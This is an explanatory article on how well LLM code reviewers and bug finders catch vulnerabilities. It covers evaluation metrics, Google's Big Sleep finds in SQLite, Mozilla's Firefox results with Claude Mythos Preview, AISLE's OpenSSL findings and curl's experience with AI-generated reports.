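# How well LLM code review catches vulnerabilities that human developers introduce

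## Code review, LLM reviewers and how their success is measured

In code review, someone other than the author reads a code change before it becomes part of the program. Most software companies and open-source projects now do this. Reviewers comment on anything from confusing names to errors. Some errors are vulnerabilities, which let an outsider read, change or disable something they shouldn't have access to. Human reviewers miss some vulnerabilities, which can then stay in the code for years.

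Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read both code and prose. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub among the companies that now offer models as security reviewers. Anyone deciding whether to use one wants to know how many real flaws it finds and how many of its alarms are false. Published answers differ a good deal, partly because studies use the same terms for different measurements.

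### From author to merge

A proposed edit is called a diff at Facebook, a changelist at Google, a pull request on GitHub and a patch in most open-source projects, according to *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022). Here, "change" is the neutral term for all of these, and "diff" means the lines that a change adds and removes.

*Critique*, by Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs, describes how Google reviews a code change. The developer edits a private copy of the code and uploads a snapshot to the review tool, which starts a set of automatic analysers. Once satisfied with the diff and the analysers' results, the developer sends the change to one or more reviewers, who comment on particular lines. The developer edits the code or answers the comments, then uploads a new snapshot, and this repeats until the reviewers approve. The developer can then merge the change into the shared code base if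 the automatic checks find no problem. In an emergency, the developer can force the change in and get the review afterwards. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of research on code review, gives much the same steps as the general pattern outside Google.

On GitHub, a reviewer finishes by choosing to comment, approve or request changes. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, a project's administrators can require approvals before any merge. Flagging a problem means reporting it and leaving the decision to people, while blocking prevents the merge until someone resolves the problem or overrides the block.

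*AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) puts the time Google spends on code review at thousands of developer-years per year, even though automatic tools do part of the work. Two of those tools predate LLM reviewers.

A static analyser uses fixed rules to search code for flaws without running the code. GitHub's *Code scanning alerts* describes one that runs periodically on the main code base and again on each pull request. In a pull request, it shows an alert only if every line the alert refers to is in the diff, so developers don't have to deal with problems that were there before their change. The check fails by default when it finds a high-severity problem, according to GitHub's *Triaging code scanning alerts in pull requests*, and a project can make that failure block the merge. Developers can dismiss alerts they judge to be false positives.

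A fuzzer runs the program on large numbers of generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. Fuzzing often runs continuously on existing code, but Google's *ClusterFuzzLite* (2021) brought it to pull requests too. In the ClusterFuzzLite announcement, Daniel Stenberg, the author of the file-transfer program curl, described fuzzing as the step that comes after human reviewers have approved the code and static analysers find no more problems.

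An LLM reviewer runs at about the same point as the static analyser, when the author opens the pull request or uploads a new version. In Anthropic's *Code Review*, several copies of a model read the diff and the surrounding code, each looking for a different class of problem. A further step tests the candidate findings against the code's behaviour and drops those that fail. The rest appear as comments on the relevant lines, alongside any from human reviewers. The product doesn't block a pull request by itself, but a team can use its output to do so.

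These tools give the developer different things to check. A fuzzer's report normally includes the input that made the program fail, which is a proof of concept (a demonstration that triggers the flaw). A static analyser's alert includes a rule and a line number. An LLM reviewer's finding is usually an argument in prose, and somebody has to decide whether it is right. This lets LLM reviewers comment on flaws for which nobody has written a rule, but it also makes their success harder to measure.

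### What an accidental vulnerability looks like

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, is a famous example and a simple one. OpenSSL supports a "heartbeat", a short message by which one computer checks that the other is still there. The sender supplies some data and states its length, and the receiver sends the same data back. In simplified form, the code did this:

```
n = length stated in the message
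copy n bytes of the message into the reply
send the reply
```

A sender can state a length of 60,000 bytes and supply only one. The program then copies whatever lies next in memory and sends that too. OpenSSL (2014) described the flaw in its advisory as a missing bounds check that could reveal up to 64 kilobytes of memory to a connected client or server. BoringSSL's *Add heartbeat extension bounds check* records the same repair in a sister library. The repair in effect adds only one condition, which makes the program discard any message too short to hold the stated amount of data.

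The faulty code entered OpenSSL in 2012 and stayed until April 2014. Every line does something reasonable. To find the mistake, a reviewer has to ask who controls n and then notice that a line is missing, which is harder than spotting a wrong line.

The information needed to judge a change is often outside the diff. Yang and colleagues give an example from Wasmtime, a program that runs other programs in isolation. A change meant that one part of the code required a different kind of index, but a caller elsewhere still supplied the old kind. The change didn't touch the caller's code, so a reviewer who read only the changed lines could not have seen the mismatch.

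### Judging a change and searching a code base

An LLM reviewer reads a proposed change and judges whether it is safe to merge, while an LLM bug finder searches existing code. The same model can do both, but success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

The reviewer starts from a diff and is supposed to report only problems that the change introduces. In practice it sometimes reports older bugs too, and Anthropic's reviewer has a separate "pre-existing" label for them. The bug finder searches a whole repository and has no such restriction. Review also catches flaws before they reach users, whereas a bug finder may be looking at code that has been running for years.

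Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, tested the same models in both roles at Airbnb. Their material was a set of confirmed vulnerabilities from the company's own records. For the reviewer's task they traced 40 of these back to the introducing change, the one that first put the flaw into the code, and gave the model that pull request. For the bug finder's task they gave it the repository as it stood just before the repair, in 49 cases. The model never saw the description of the flaw. The shares that each model found, before the authors tried to improve the prompts, were:

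| Model | As reviewer (40 cases) | As bug finder (49 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

The table shows that a figure from one task can't stand in for a figure from the other, even for the same model. It doesn't show that searching a repository is the easier task, because the prompts differed greatly. The reviewer's prompt called for strict filtering and told the model to prefer missing a theoretical problem over raising noise. The bug finder's prompt called for a full audit, included worked examples of common flaws and listed the files to audit, which narrows the search considerably. The samples are also small, and most of the differences between models could be chance.

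### The four outcomes

Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 changes, 200 of which contain a vulnerability, and flags each one or lets it pass. These numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable changes | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Sound changes | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Suppose an LLM reviews 1,000 code changes, of which 200 contain one vulnerability each and 800 are sound. It finds 120 of the vulnerabilities and wrongly flags 40 of the sound changes. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of real vulnerabilities that the reviewer finds, which here is 120 of 200, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of sound changes that it wrongly flags, which is 40 of 800, or 5%. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, which is 120 of 160, or 75%.

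People sometimes use "false positive rate" to mean the share of flags that are wrong, which is 25% in this table, rather than the share of non-vulnerable code that is flagged. The two rates have different denominators, and a tool that flags 5% of non-vulnerable code can easily be wrong in 80% of its flags.

Precision follows from the other two measures once one knows how common vulnerable changes are. Write r for recall, f for the false positive rate and v for the share of changes that are vulnerable. Out of N changes, vN are vulnerable and the reviewer rightly flags rvN of them. The other (1 − v)N are sound and it wrongly flags f(1 − v)N. Dividing the right flags by all flags, N cancels:

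precision = rv / (rv + f(1 − v))

With r = 0.6, f = 0.05 and v = 0.2, precision is 75%, as shown in the table. If only 2% of changes are vulnerable, the same reviewer finds 12 of the 20 vulnerable changes in every 1,000 and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 sound ones, so its precision drops to 12 out of 61, or about 20%. For half of its flags to be right, its false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to roughly 1.2%. A low false positive rate matters most where a flag can block a merge.

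Test collections can also raise precision. *Sphinx* (2026), a benchmark for code review in general, uses 500 changes per programming language, 450 of which contain a bug. The imaginary reviewer above would score 99% precision on that mix. The 50 sound changes are still valuable, because f cannot be measured without any. But how informative a precision figure is depends on the mix of changes behind it. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because a reviewer that never flags anything is right 98% of the time when 2% of changes are vulnerable.

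A model's r and f also depend on its prompt. Airbnb's instruction to stay silent when in doubt probably lowers both, and a prompt that rewards thoroughness would tend to raise both. A recall figure quoted without a measure of false alarms therefore doesn't show whether the reviewer is better at detecting vulnerabilities or just flags more code.

### Reviews, comments and diagnoses

The table treats each change as one case with one answer, but real reviewers often write several comments per change. If a review of a vulnerable change has five comments and only one correctly describes the flaw, the review is scored as a success and the change counts fully towards recall. The precision per comment is only 20%, however, and the developer had to read four wrong comments.

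Researchers use both units, as well as others. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) defines precision per finding, as the share of a model's findings that match real issues. Some datasets in *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (2026) use the pull request as the unit, while others use the commit or a chunk of code.

Yang and colleagues report a measure in between. Their benchmark, SecPRBench, counts a change as solved if any finding explains its vulnerability, and separately records how often the first finding does so. For Grok 4.6, the model with the highest recall, the first figure is 78.1% and the second is between 46% and 56%. A developer who reads only the first finding would therefore miss many of the vulnerabilities counted in the 78.1%. Reporting more findings can also raise recall. Anthropic's security harness (the program around a model that gives it tools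 and a sequence of steps) found six vulnerabilities that none of the eight models had found in ordinary review, and each of those six reports contained more than a dozen findings.

The other dozen were not necessarily wrong. Test-makers know about only one or a few vulnerabilities in a change, so a finding that matches none of them may still be real. In one of the Airbnb cases, the model missed the private-message leak it was meant to find but reported eight findings about missing access checks in the same service, all of which may be genuine. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri therefore measure only recall and don't count unmatched findings as false positives. That seems right, but a team can't learn from recall how much noise to expect.

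A review comment can also correctly flag a change as unsafe but identify the wrong flaw. The developer may then fix a problem that doesn't exist and merge the real vulnerability. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separately scores the reviewer's verdict on whether the change is safe to merge and its diagnosis of which flaw makes it unsafe. The benchmark includes corrected versions of vulnerable code to catch reviewers that object to anything that looks security-sensitive.

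### What each kind of evidence can measure

Google's Big Sleep, an LLM bug finder, started from a recent change to the database program SQLite and found a loosely related vulnerability before it reached a release. This case report shows that a model can find such a vulnerability, but calculating how often it succeeds would also require counting the attempts that found nothing.

Large bug-finding campaigns produce many reports, and maintainers confirm some and reject others. The share they confirm is the precision, but nobody can calculate recall without knowing how many flaws the search missed.

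Measuring recall requires a controlled test on flaws whose locations are known in advance. SecPRBench has 265 such cases, each built around a historical change and its vulnerability. These are flaws that somebody eventually found, and those nobody has found yet may be harder to detect. Because all 265 changes are vulnerable, the test can't measure v, the share of ordinary changes that are vulnerable. Comparing models with people requires another experiment, in which both review the same changes under similar conditions.

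Data from deployed systems show what reviews cost, how long they take and how developers respond to them. Anthropic says its reviews average 15 to 25 dollars and 20 minutes each, and its dashboard counts the comments that developers resolved by addressing the issue. This count is useful but imperfect, because developers sometimes edit harmless code to satisfy a comment and sometimes ignore a comment that is right. A vulnerability that both the model and the human reviewers missed doesn't appear in these figures until someone finds it.

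## Google's Big Sleep and the SQLite flaw

In early October 2024, a language-model agent at Google found a memory flaw in SQLite, a small database engine that runs inside many other programs. Google Project Zero reported the flaw to the SQLite developers, who fixed it the same day, before the flaw appeared in an official release. The team believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown and exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. But Google acknowledged that other AI tools had already found other kinds of flaws, as ITPro noted in *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability*.

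The Big Sleep agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now an old model. But the team published the faulty code and parts of the agent's log, so readers can follow how the agent found the flaw.

### From Naptime to Big Sleep

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, mostly by reading source code and reverse-engineering compiled programs. In June 2024 two of its members, Glazunov and Brand (2024), introduced Naptime, a harness meant to let a language model analyze a program as a human security researcher would. They hoped such a system would eventually find "unfuzzable" vulnerabilities, which fuzzers can't reach. Naptime gave the model a code browser, Python for writing scripts, a debugger and a way to report results, according to Theori's *Offensive Security with Large Language Models (1)*. The model could test a guess by running the program in the debugger.

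Naptime's first results came from CyberSecEval 2, a set of security exercises from Meta. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI*, Naptime with GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00 on the buffer overflow exercises, compared with 0.05 in Meta's paper. On the harder memory corruption exercises, it scored 0.76, compared with 0.24. The researchers warned against reading too much into these scores, because every exercise contains a bug and the way to reach it is always the same, neither of which is guaranteed in real code.

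Naptime became Big Sleep when Google DeepMind joined the project, and SQLite was its first extensive test on real software. Another team's system had found a less serious SQLite flaw at a competition earlier that year, and the Big Sleep team wanted to see if theirs could find a worse one.

Big Sleep used variant analysis, which means searching for bugs similar to a known one. A programmer who makes a mistake in one place has often made a similar one elsewhere, and the first fix shows what to look for. Project Zero kept seeing attackers exploit variants of flaws that developers had already fixed, so fuzzing evidently wasn't catching these variants. The team also thought variant analysis suited language models better than an open-ended search, because a known bug gives the model a concrete theory to start from.

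For the SQLite experiment, the Big Sleep team collected recent commits (changes already merged into the code) and removed those that were trivial or only touched documentation. It then gave the agent a commit's message and diff and asked it to look for related problems that might remain in the current code. As described, the selection wasn't limited to commits that fixed vulnerabilities. The agent started from a diff, as an LLM reviewer does, but searched the existing code for bugs.

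### A column numbered −1

SQLite has virtual tables, whose rows come from code instead of storage. One, `generate_series(1,10,1)`, behaves like a table of the numbers from 1 to 10. Before SQLite runs a query on a virtual table, it calls one of the table's functions to find out which of the query's conditions could speed up the search. The function receives a list of conditions, each with the number of the column it restricts.

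Column numbers normally start at 0. But SQLite also lets a query refer to a row by its ROWID, which isn't an ordinary column, and a condition on ROWID has the column number −1. Every function that reads the column number has to allow for this. The one belonging to `generate_series`, called `seriesBestIndex`, didn't. In simplified form, it did this:

```
for each condition i in the list:
    slot = column number - 1
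    check that slot is 0, 1 or 2
    if the condition is an equality: slots[slot] = i
```

This part of the function is meant to handle the start, stop and step columns. They are numbered 1 to 3, so subtracting 1 gives a valid position in the array `slots`. ROWID is numbered −1, so the result is −2. SQLite is written in C, which doesn't check array positions, so the last line writes to the memory just before the array.

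The check in the third line is an assertion, a statement that stops the program if one of the developer's assumptions is false. Developers use assertions to catch mistakes during testing, and SQLite's release builds leave this one out. A debug build therefore stops at the third line, while a release build continues and writes outside the array. In the team's tests, the write corrupted half of the pointer that the loop uses to find the next condition, and the loop followed the corrupted pointer on its next pass. The team considered this likely exploitable, though the exact effect depends on the compiler and its settings.

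In the SQLite code, the developer had written down the assumption, whereas Heartbleed's code had no check. A careful human reviewer could have asked what guaranteed that assumption. The answer was in a comment elsewhere in the code, beside the definition of the column number, which gives −1 as the value for ROWID. A reviewer reading only `seriesBestIndex` would have had to know this already or look it up.

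### How the agent reached the flaw

The seed commit that the agent received in the successful run was large and mostly unrelated to the flaw. It corrected how SQLite looks up conditions shared by several branches of an OR in queries on virtual tables. The agent summarised the change reasonably well. It then suggested that the most likely vulnerability was in two query planner functions that handle the positions of conditions, `allocateIndexInfo` and `whereLoopAddVirtualOne`, but the flaw it eventually found was in neither.

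After reading more of the code, the agent adapted a test that came with the commit and ran it in the debugger. The test failed because it needed the `tcl` extension, which the team's build of SQLite didn't include. The agent worked out the cause from the error message and searched the source for an available virtual table. It found several and picked `generate_series`.

In other runs the model went to `generate_series` without searching, apparently from prior knowledge. The team said the agent seemed to know a lot more about SQLite than they did. SQLite's source code and documentation have been public for many years and are very probably in the training data. An agent might therefore do worse on a company's private code, though the experiment can't show how much worse.

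At this stage the agent had only a vague goal, which was to trigger some kind of "incorrect constraint handling" in `whereLoopAddVirtualOne`. When SQLite runs that function on a `generate_series` table, it then calls `seriesBestIndex`. The assertion failed there, revealing a slightly different bug from the one the agent was looking for.

Only after the crash did its explanation become precise. It traced the failure to the column number, noted that conditions on ROWID use −1, and wrote a query to trigger exactly that case:

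```
SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;
```

The query crashed the program as predicted, and the agent wrote a summary that the team thought was almost ready to send to the developers. In its reasoning, the agent mistakenly listed `step` as column 2 and `stop` as column 3, while a comment in the code puts `stop` first. The mistake did not affect the result, because the query triggers the flaw whatever the order of those columns.

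Before the crash, the agent's theory would have made a poor review comment. It identified the right general area but named the wrong functions and no specific mistake, so a developer who followed it up could easily have found nothing. The agent diagnosed the flaw by running the program. An LLM reviewer that only reads code can't do that, and may well stop at a similarly vague theory.

The debug build also helped, because it stopped the program at the line where the assumption failed. In a release build, the same query would have corrupted memory first, and the program might then have crashed somewhere less informative or not at all.

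### Why fuzzing missed it

A short query triggers the crash, yet years of heavy fuzzing by SQLite's developers and others had missed the flaw. The team found mundane reasons for this. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects, tested a build without `generate_series`, and a second fuzzing program contained an older copy of `seriesBestIndex` that didn't have the flaw, so neither could have found it however long it ran. A third configuration tested the same command-line program that the agent had used, but few people seemed to use that configuration.

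The team then tried to find the flaw with AFL, a popular fuzzer. AFL randomly alters a collection of example inputs, keeping any altered input that makes the program run code earlier ones hadn't reached, and then altering it further. The team checked that the examples included the words `generate_series` and `rowid`, but AFL didn't find the flaw in 150 CPU-hours. They also tried making the task easier, for instance by adding the necessary words to AFL's dictionary of SQL terms. AFL still seemed able to find the flaw quickly only when one of the examples was already very close to the crashing query.

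Their explanation was that code coverage is a poor guide to this flaw. An ordinary condition on the start column probably runs much the same lines of `seriesBestIndex` as a condition on ROWID, and only the column number differs. If so, coverage doesn't show AFL whether an input is closer to triggering the flaw.

The comparison was too limited to show that the agent beat fuzzing. The 150 CPU-hours amount to about six days on a single processor core, which is little by the standards of continuous fuzzing, and the team doesn't say how much computing the agent used. AFL is also badly suited to SQL, as the team admits, because most random changes produce a query that SQLite rejects before doing anything with it. A fuzzer written for its target could generate valid queries, and the team thought such a fuzzer would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities. They also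 called their results highly experimental.

The comparison does support the claim that the agent found a flaw in a gap that existing fuzzing had left. Such gaps are probably common, since somebody has to configure a fuzzer for each part of a program and keep the configuration up to date. The agent chose `generate_series` without anyone telling it that this part was untested. Google has continued to use fuzzing, and the Chrome security team's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes it as still especially effective for bugs that involve distant parts of the code.

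### Failed runs and the missing introducing change

Google Project Zero describes one successful run and mentions others in passing. It doesn't report how many commits or runs it tried, or how many findings were false, so the case gives no estimate of recall or precision.

In the published run, the agent reported success only after it had crashed the program. If the team always required a crash, that rule would have removed most false findings before a person saw them, but also real flaws that don't cause a crash, such as the missing access checks found in the Airbnb test.

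The experiment didn't test code review either, because the SQLite developers had already merged the faulty code. The older copy of `seriesBestIndex` lacked the flaw, so some later change must have introduced it. The team doesn't identify that change and apparently never asked the agent to review it. If shown the change and the relevant function, Big Sleep might have caught the flaw, or it might have made only a vague comment about constraint handling.

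The seed commit was only loosely related to the flaw. The team says people doing variant analysis often come across one problem while trying to understand another. But an LLM reviewer restricted to problems that the change introduces would have had no reason to report the ROWID flaw on this commit, and a benchmark built around the seed commit might have scored the flaw as an unmatched finding.

The agent found the flaw after the merge but before the release, early enough to protect users. For a project that releases every few weeks, regularly searching recently merged code could prevent much of the same harm as review before the merge. A company that deploys each change as soon as it is merged has no time for such a search before the code is in use.

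### A second SQLite flaw, with clues

In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another flaw in SQLite, listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-6965. It affected aggregate queries, which compute values such as sums and counts over many rows. SQLite stored the position of each column used in such a query as a number that couldn't exceed 32,767. With more columns than that, the stored number was wrong, and SQLite could access memory outside an array. Coopersmith (2025), in *SQLite*, locates the mistake in the function `findOrCreateAggInfoColumn` and says the repaired version, 3.50.2, was released on 28 June 2025. MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025) lists all earlier versions as affected, so this flaw, unlike the first, had reached users.

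Writing for Google in *A summer of security*, Walker (2025) said that only attackers knew of the flaw and that Google had stopped them from using it. He believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability. In The Record's *Google says 'Big Sleep' AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, a Google spokesperson said the company's threat intelligence group had found traces of attackers preparing to use an unknown flaw, but couldn't tell which flaw it was. The group passed what it called limited indicators to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find it. Google wouldn't say who the attackers were or what the indicators were, so outsiders can't tell how much the indicators helped Big Sleep find the flaw.

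Walker writes that Big Sleep discovered the flaw, but the MITRE record lists Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group as the finder, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". The record is probably more accurate about how the work was divided. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, adds that a human in the agent's place would have had to go through two versions of the source code by hand. This suggests that the agent was comparing versions, which would be closer to reading a very large diff than to searching SQLite with no starting point. But neither Walker nor Joyce describes the run in detail.

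The clues made finding a flaw more likely than in ordinary code review, where most changes are sound. The searchers knew that a flaw existed and had some idea where to look, so they could check many wrong candidates to find the right one. Success under those conditions is valuable to a security team, but it is weak evidence of how well the agent would review ordinary changes.

The flaw's severity is somewhat uncertain. Google called it critical, but the score in its own catalogue entry is 7.2 out of 10, which counts as high. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025) lists that score alongside a 9.8, which counts as critical, from an older version of the scoring system. SQLite's developers generally distrust such entries, which they don't write and say often contain inaccuracies. They also argue that anyone who can run arbitrary SQL can already put a database out of action. An attacker needs that same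 ability to exploit CVE-2025-6965, but corrupting memory can do more damage than an outage, so their argument doesn't rule out that the flaw was serious.

### Later counts

In August 2025 Google published 20 vulnerabilities in programs such as an image converter, a set of printer filters and the Redis database. Heather Adkins, a Google vice president for security, called them the first 20 that the company had reported from Big Sleep (Deccan Chronicle, *Google's AI Agent 'Big Sleep' Flags 20 Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*). Google gave them all the same priority for repair, though their potential impact ranged from low to high (iTnews, *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*).

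A Google spokesperson told reporters that the agent had found and reproduced each flaw without human help, and that a human expert had then checked it before Google reported it (Dataconomy, 2025). The 20 flaws are therefore those that passed the check. The spokesperson didn't say how many the expert rejected, so Big Sleep's precision can't be calculated from the statement. The maintainers of FFmpeg, a video program, dismissed one report that had passed the check, about the format of a 1995 game, as "CVE slop", according to It's FOSS in *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*.

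Those 20 appear to be the last count that Google has published for Big Sleep alone. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* credits Big Sleep and a companion tool, CodeMender, with "incredible success" in protecting the company's own systems, but gives no number. The Chrome team reported in July 2026 that the two tools now run every 24 hours on all changes to Chrome, and that in May 2026 they kept more than 20 vulnerabilities, at least one of them critical, from reaching production. The team describes these vulnerabilities as "blocked", but because the tools run only once a day, they may well have found some of them after the code was merged.

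According to the same account, Chrome's developers fixed 1,072 security bugs in versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. Google doesn't say how many of these Big Sleep found, so the total doesn't measure Big Sleep's performance. The Chrome team built a separate Gemini-based harness in early 2026, which found a flaw that had been in the code for more than 13 years, and outside researchers were also sending in far more reports than before.

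For code review, the 20 or so vulnerabilities from May are more relevant than the 1,072 fixes. The SQLite experiment used commits the team had selected by hand, whereas the Chrome tools check every change, including sound ones. If Google also published the number of false alarms, a month of such use would be enough to calculate the tools' precision.

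## Large bug-finding campaigns and the maintainers who receive the reports

Big Sleep first found a single flaw in SQLite. By the spring of 2026, companies were running LLM bug finders on browsers, operating systems and cryptographic libraries, and getting hundreds or thousands of results. Most of this code was mature and had passed human review, so human reviewers had missed nearly every confirmed flaw. The maintainers, who look after a project and decide what goes into it, had to read and answer the reports.

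### Firefox

Claude Mythos Preview found 271 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in version 150 of its Firefox browser. Mythos Preview is a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected organisations. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), 180 of the bugs were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. High severity means that ordinary use, such as opening a web page, can trigger the bug. Mozilla judges this from the type of crash, usually without building a working attack. To take over a computer, an attacker would normally have to combine several bugs, because Firefox runs code from web pages in a sandbox, a process with few privileges.

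Two of the bugs that Mozilla has described were 15 and 20 years old. A third, which fuzzers had missed for years, involved table cells that extend over several rows. A web page states how many rows a cell covers, and Firefox limited that number to fit into 16 bits, which hold values up to 65,535. But a value of 0 means that the cell extends over all remaining rows, and this bypassed the limit. In a table with more than 65,535 rows, the stored number then overflowed. The mistake is similar to the one with the column count in SQLite's CVE-2025-6965.

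In Mozilla's early experiments, models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read risky code without running it and raised too many false alarms for wider use. The harness Mozilla built in 2026 lets the model write a test case and run it, so the model can drop suspected bugs that it can't reproduce. Each job covers one file. The core instruction is roughly that this part of the code contains a bug and the model should find and demonstrate it. Other steps remove duplicates and pass the remaining bugs to the engineers.

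Mozilla was searching its own code, so the people who confirmed the bugs also had to fix them. That makes its figure of 271 more reliable than a count of reports. But Mozilla doesn't say how many findings its engineers rejected, so outsiders can't calculate the precision. The work was heavy even for a large organisation. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code.

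### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing when it presented Claude Mythos Preview in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The project gives the model to organisations that maintain important software. After a month, the initial group of about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Outsiders can't check that total, because most of the details are secret until users have installed the fixes. One partner, Cloudflare, reported 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model's false positive rate was better than that of human testers, but Anthropic doesn't give either rate.

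The public record is better for open-source software, where Anthropic ran the search itself. It scanned more than 1,000 projects and passed some of the findings to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write the report for the maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard. On 2 November 2026 they were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
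| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only a sixth of the candidates. Echo, a software security company whose analysis appears in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, pointed out that the reviewed findings were probably not a random sample, and Anthropic says it prioritizes the more severe ones. Precision could be much lower among the rest. The 94.2% also includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though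 a slow one.

The model was less accurate at judging severity. In May, Anthropic had results for 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 90.6% of them as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical. Echo looked at 27 findings with published CVE numbers and found that the model had overstated the severity of 13 and understated that of one. Only one of its eight critical ratings held. In Temporal, a program for coordinating long-running jobs, the model described an attacker who could control other users' workflows. Temporal's maintainers rated the flaw low because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential, a requirement that is hard to infer from source code alone.

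By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the findings reported to them. Some of the delay is normal, since maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But in May, several had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to write fixes.

### OpenSSL

AISLE, a security company, began running its own system on OpenSSL in August 2025. On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL announced twelve new vulnerabilities, and AISLE says its system found all of them. According to HackingPassion, the maintainers confirmed the vulnerabilities and rated one high, one moderate and ten low. Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* (2026) reported that several had been in the code for years, some since 1998.

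Not all of them were old. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* lists the moderate one as affecting only versions 3.4 to 3.6. Like Heartbleed, it was caused by a missing check. OpenSSL didn't validate some of the values in a file that stores keys and certificates, so a malicious file could make it write outside its memory. OpenSSL credits two AISLE researchers and one person from another company with finding it.

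AISLE says it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL CVEs assigned in 2025, a claim Schneier quotes in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*. In *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, Fort also credits the company with five of the seven flaws that OpenSSL announced on 7 April 2026, and says half of its findings came with fixes that OpenSSL accepted. According to TechRadar, the reports also drew praise for their quality.

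"Twelve out of twelve" means that AISLE had found all the flaws announced that day, not that its recall was 100%. Other people found two of the seven in April. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a later search of OpenSSL that found another, CVE-2026-34183, and Anthropic's dashboard lists one more. Unless all of these came from newer code, AISLE's first search had missed some. Agarwal also notes that AISLE hasn't published a false positive rate.

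### What curl received

Mozilla, Anthropic and AISLE were all describing their own searches. The best source for the maintainers' side is Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a file-transfer program that runs in phones, cars and most other connected devices. He regularly publishes figures on the security reports that curl receives. The maintainers received so many in 2026 that they stopped accepting them for all of July. Stenberg (2026) announced the break in advance in *curl summer of bliss*.

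In April 2019, curl began paying for vulnerability reports through the bug-bounty platform HackerOne. The bounty led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than 100,000 dollars in rewards, according to Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. In earlier years, more than 15% of submissions were real vulnerabilities, but the share fell below 5% in 2025, and curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. Stenberg blamed an explosion of "AI slop", meaning plausible reports of problems that didn't exist. He also thought that human reporters were doing worse than before, and that many would rather exaggerate a problem than help fix it. The 5% covers all submissions, so it doesn't measure any particular model's precision.

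Around the same time, curl's developers were getting good results from language models. They had scanned the code with AISLE's system, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security. These tools led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, and Stenberg thinks a dozen or more of the findings were published as vulnerabilities.

The invented reports practically stopped in the spring of 2026, as Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, and other posts that autumn, was still having to explain to people who assumed otherwise. Well-researched reports replaced them. By late May, curl was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Nearly all involved AI, and many came with a working proof of concept. Yet most still didn't describe a vulnerability:

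| Reports to curl in 2026 | Number | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| One week in April, all sources | 7 | 1 |
| Mythos Preview scan, May | 5 | 1 |
| Trail of Bits engineer, June | 22 | 1 |
| Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, November | 45 | 5 |

The April row comes from Stenberg's weekly mail of 11 April 2026 and the June row from his mail of 12 June 2026. The engineer from Trail of Bits, a security firm, had spent a week on curl, presumably with OpenAI's models. The 22 issues varied in severity, so this row isn't a fair measure of how many claimed vulnerabilities were real.

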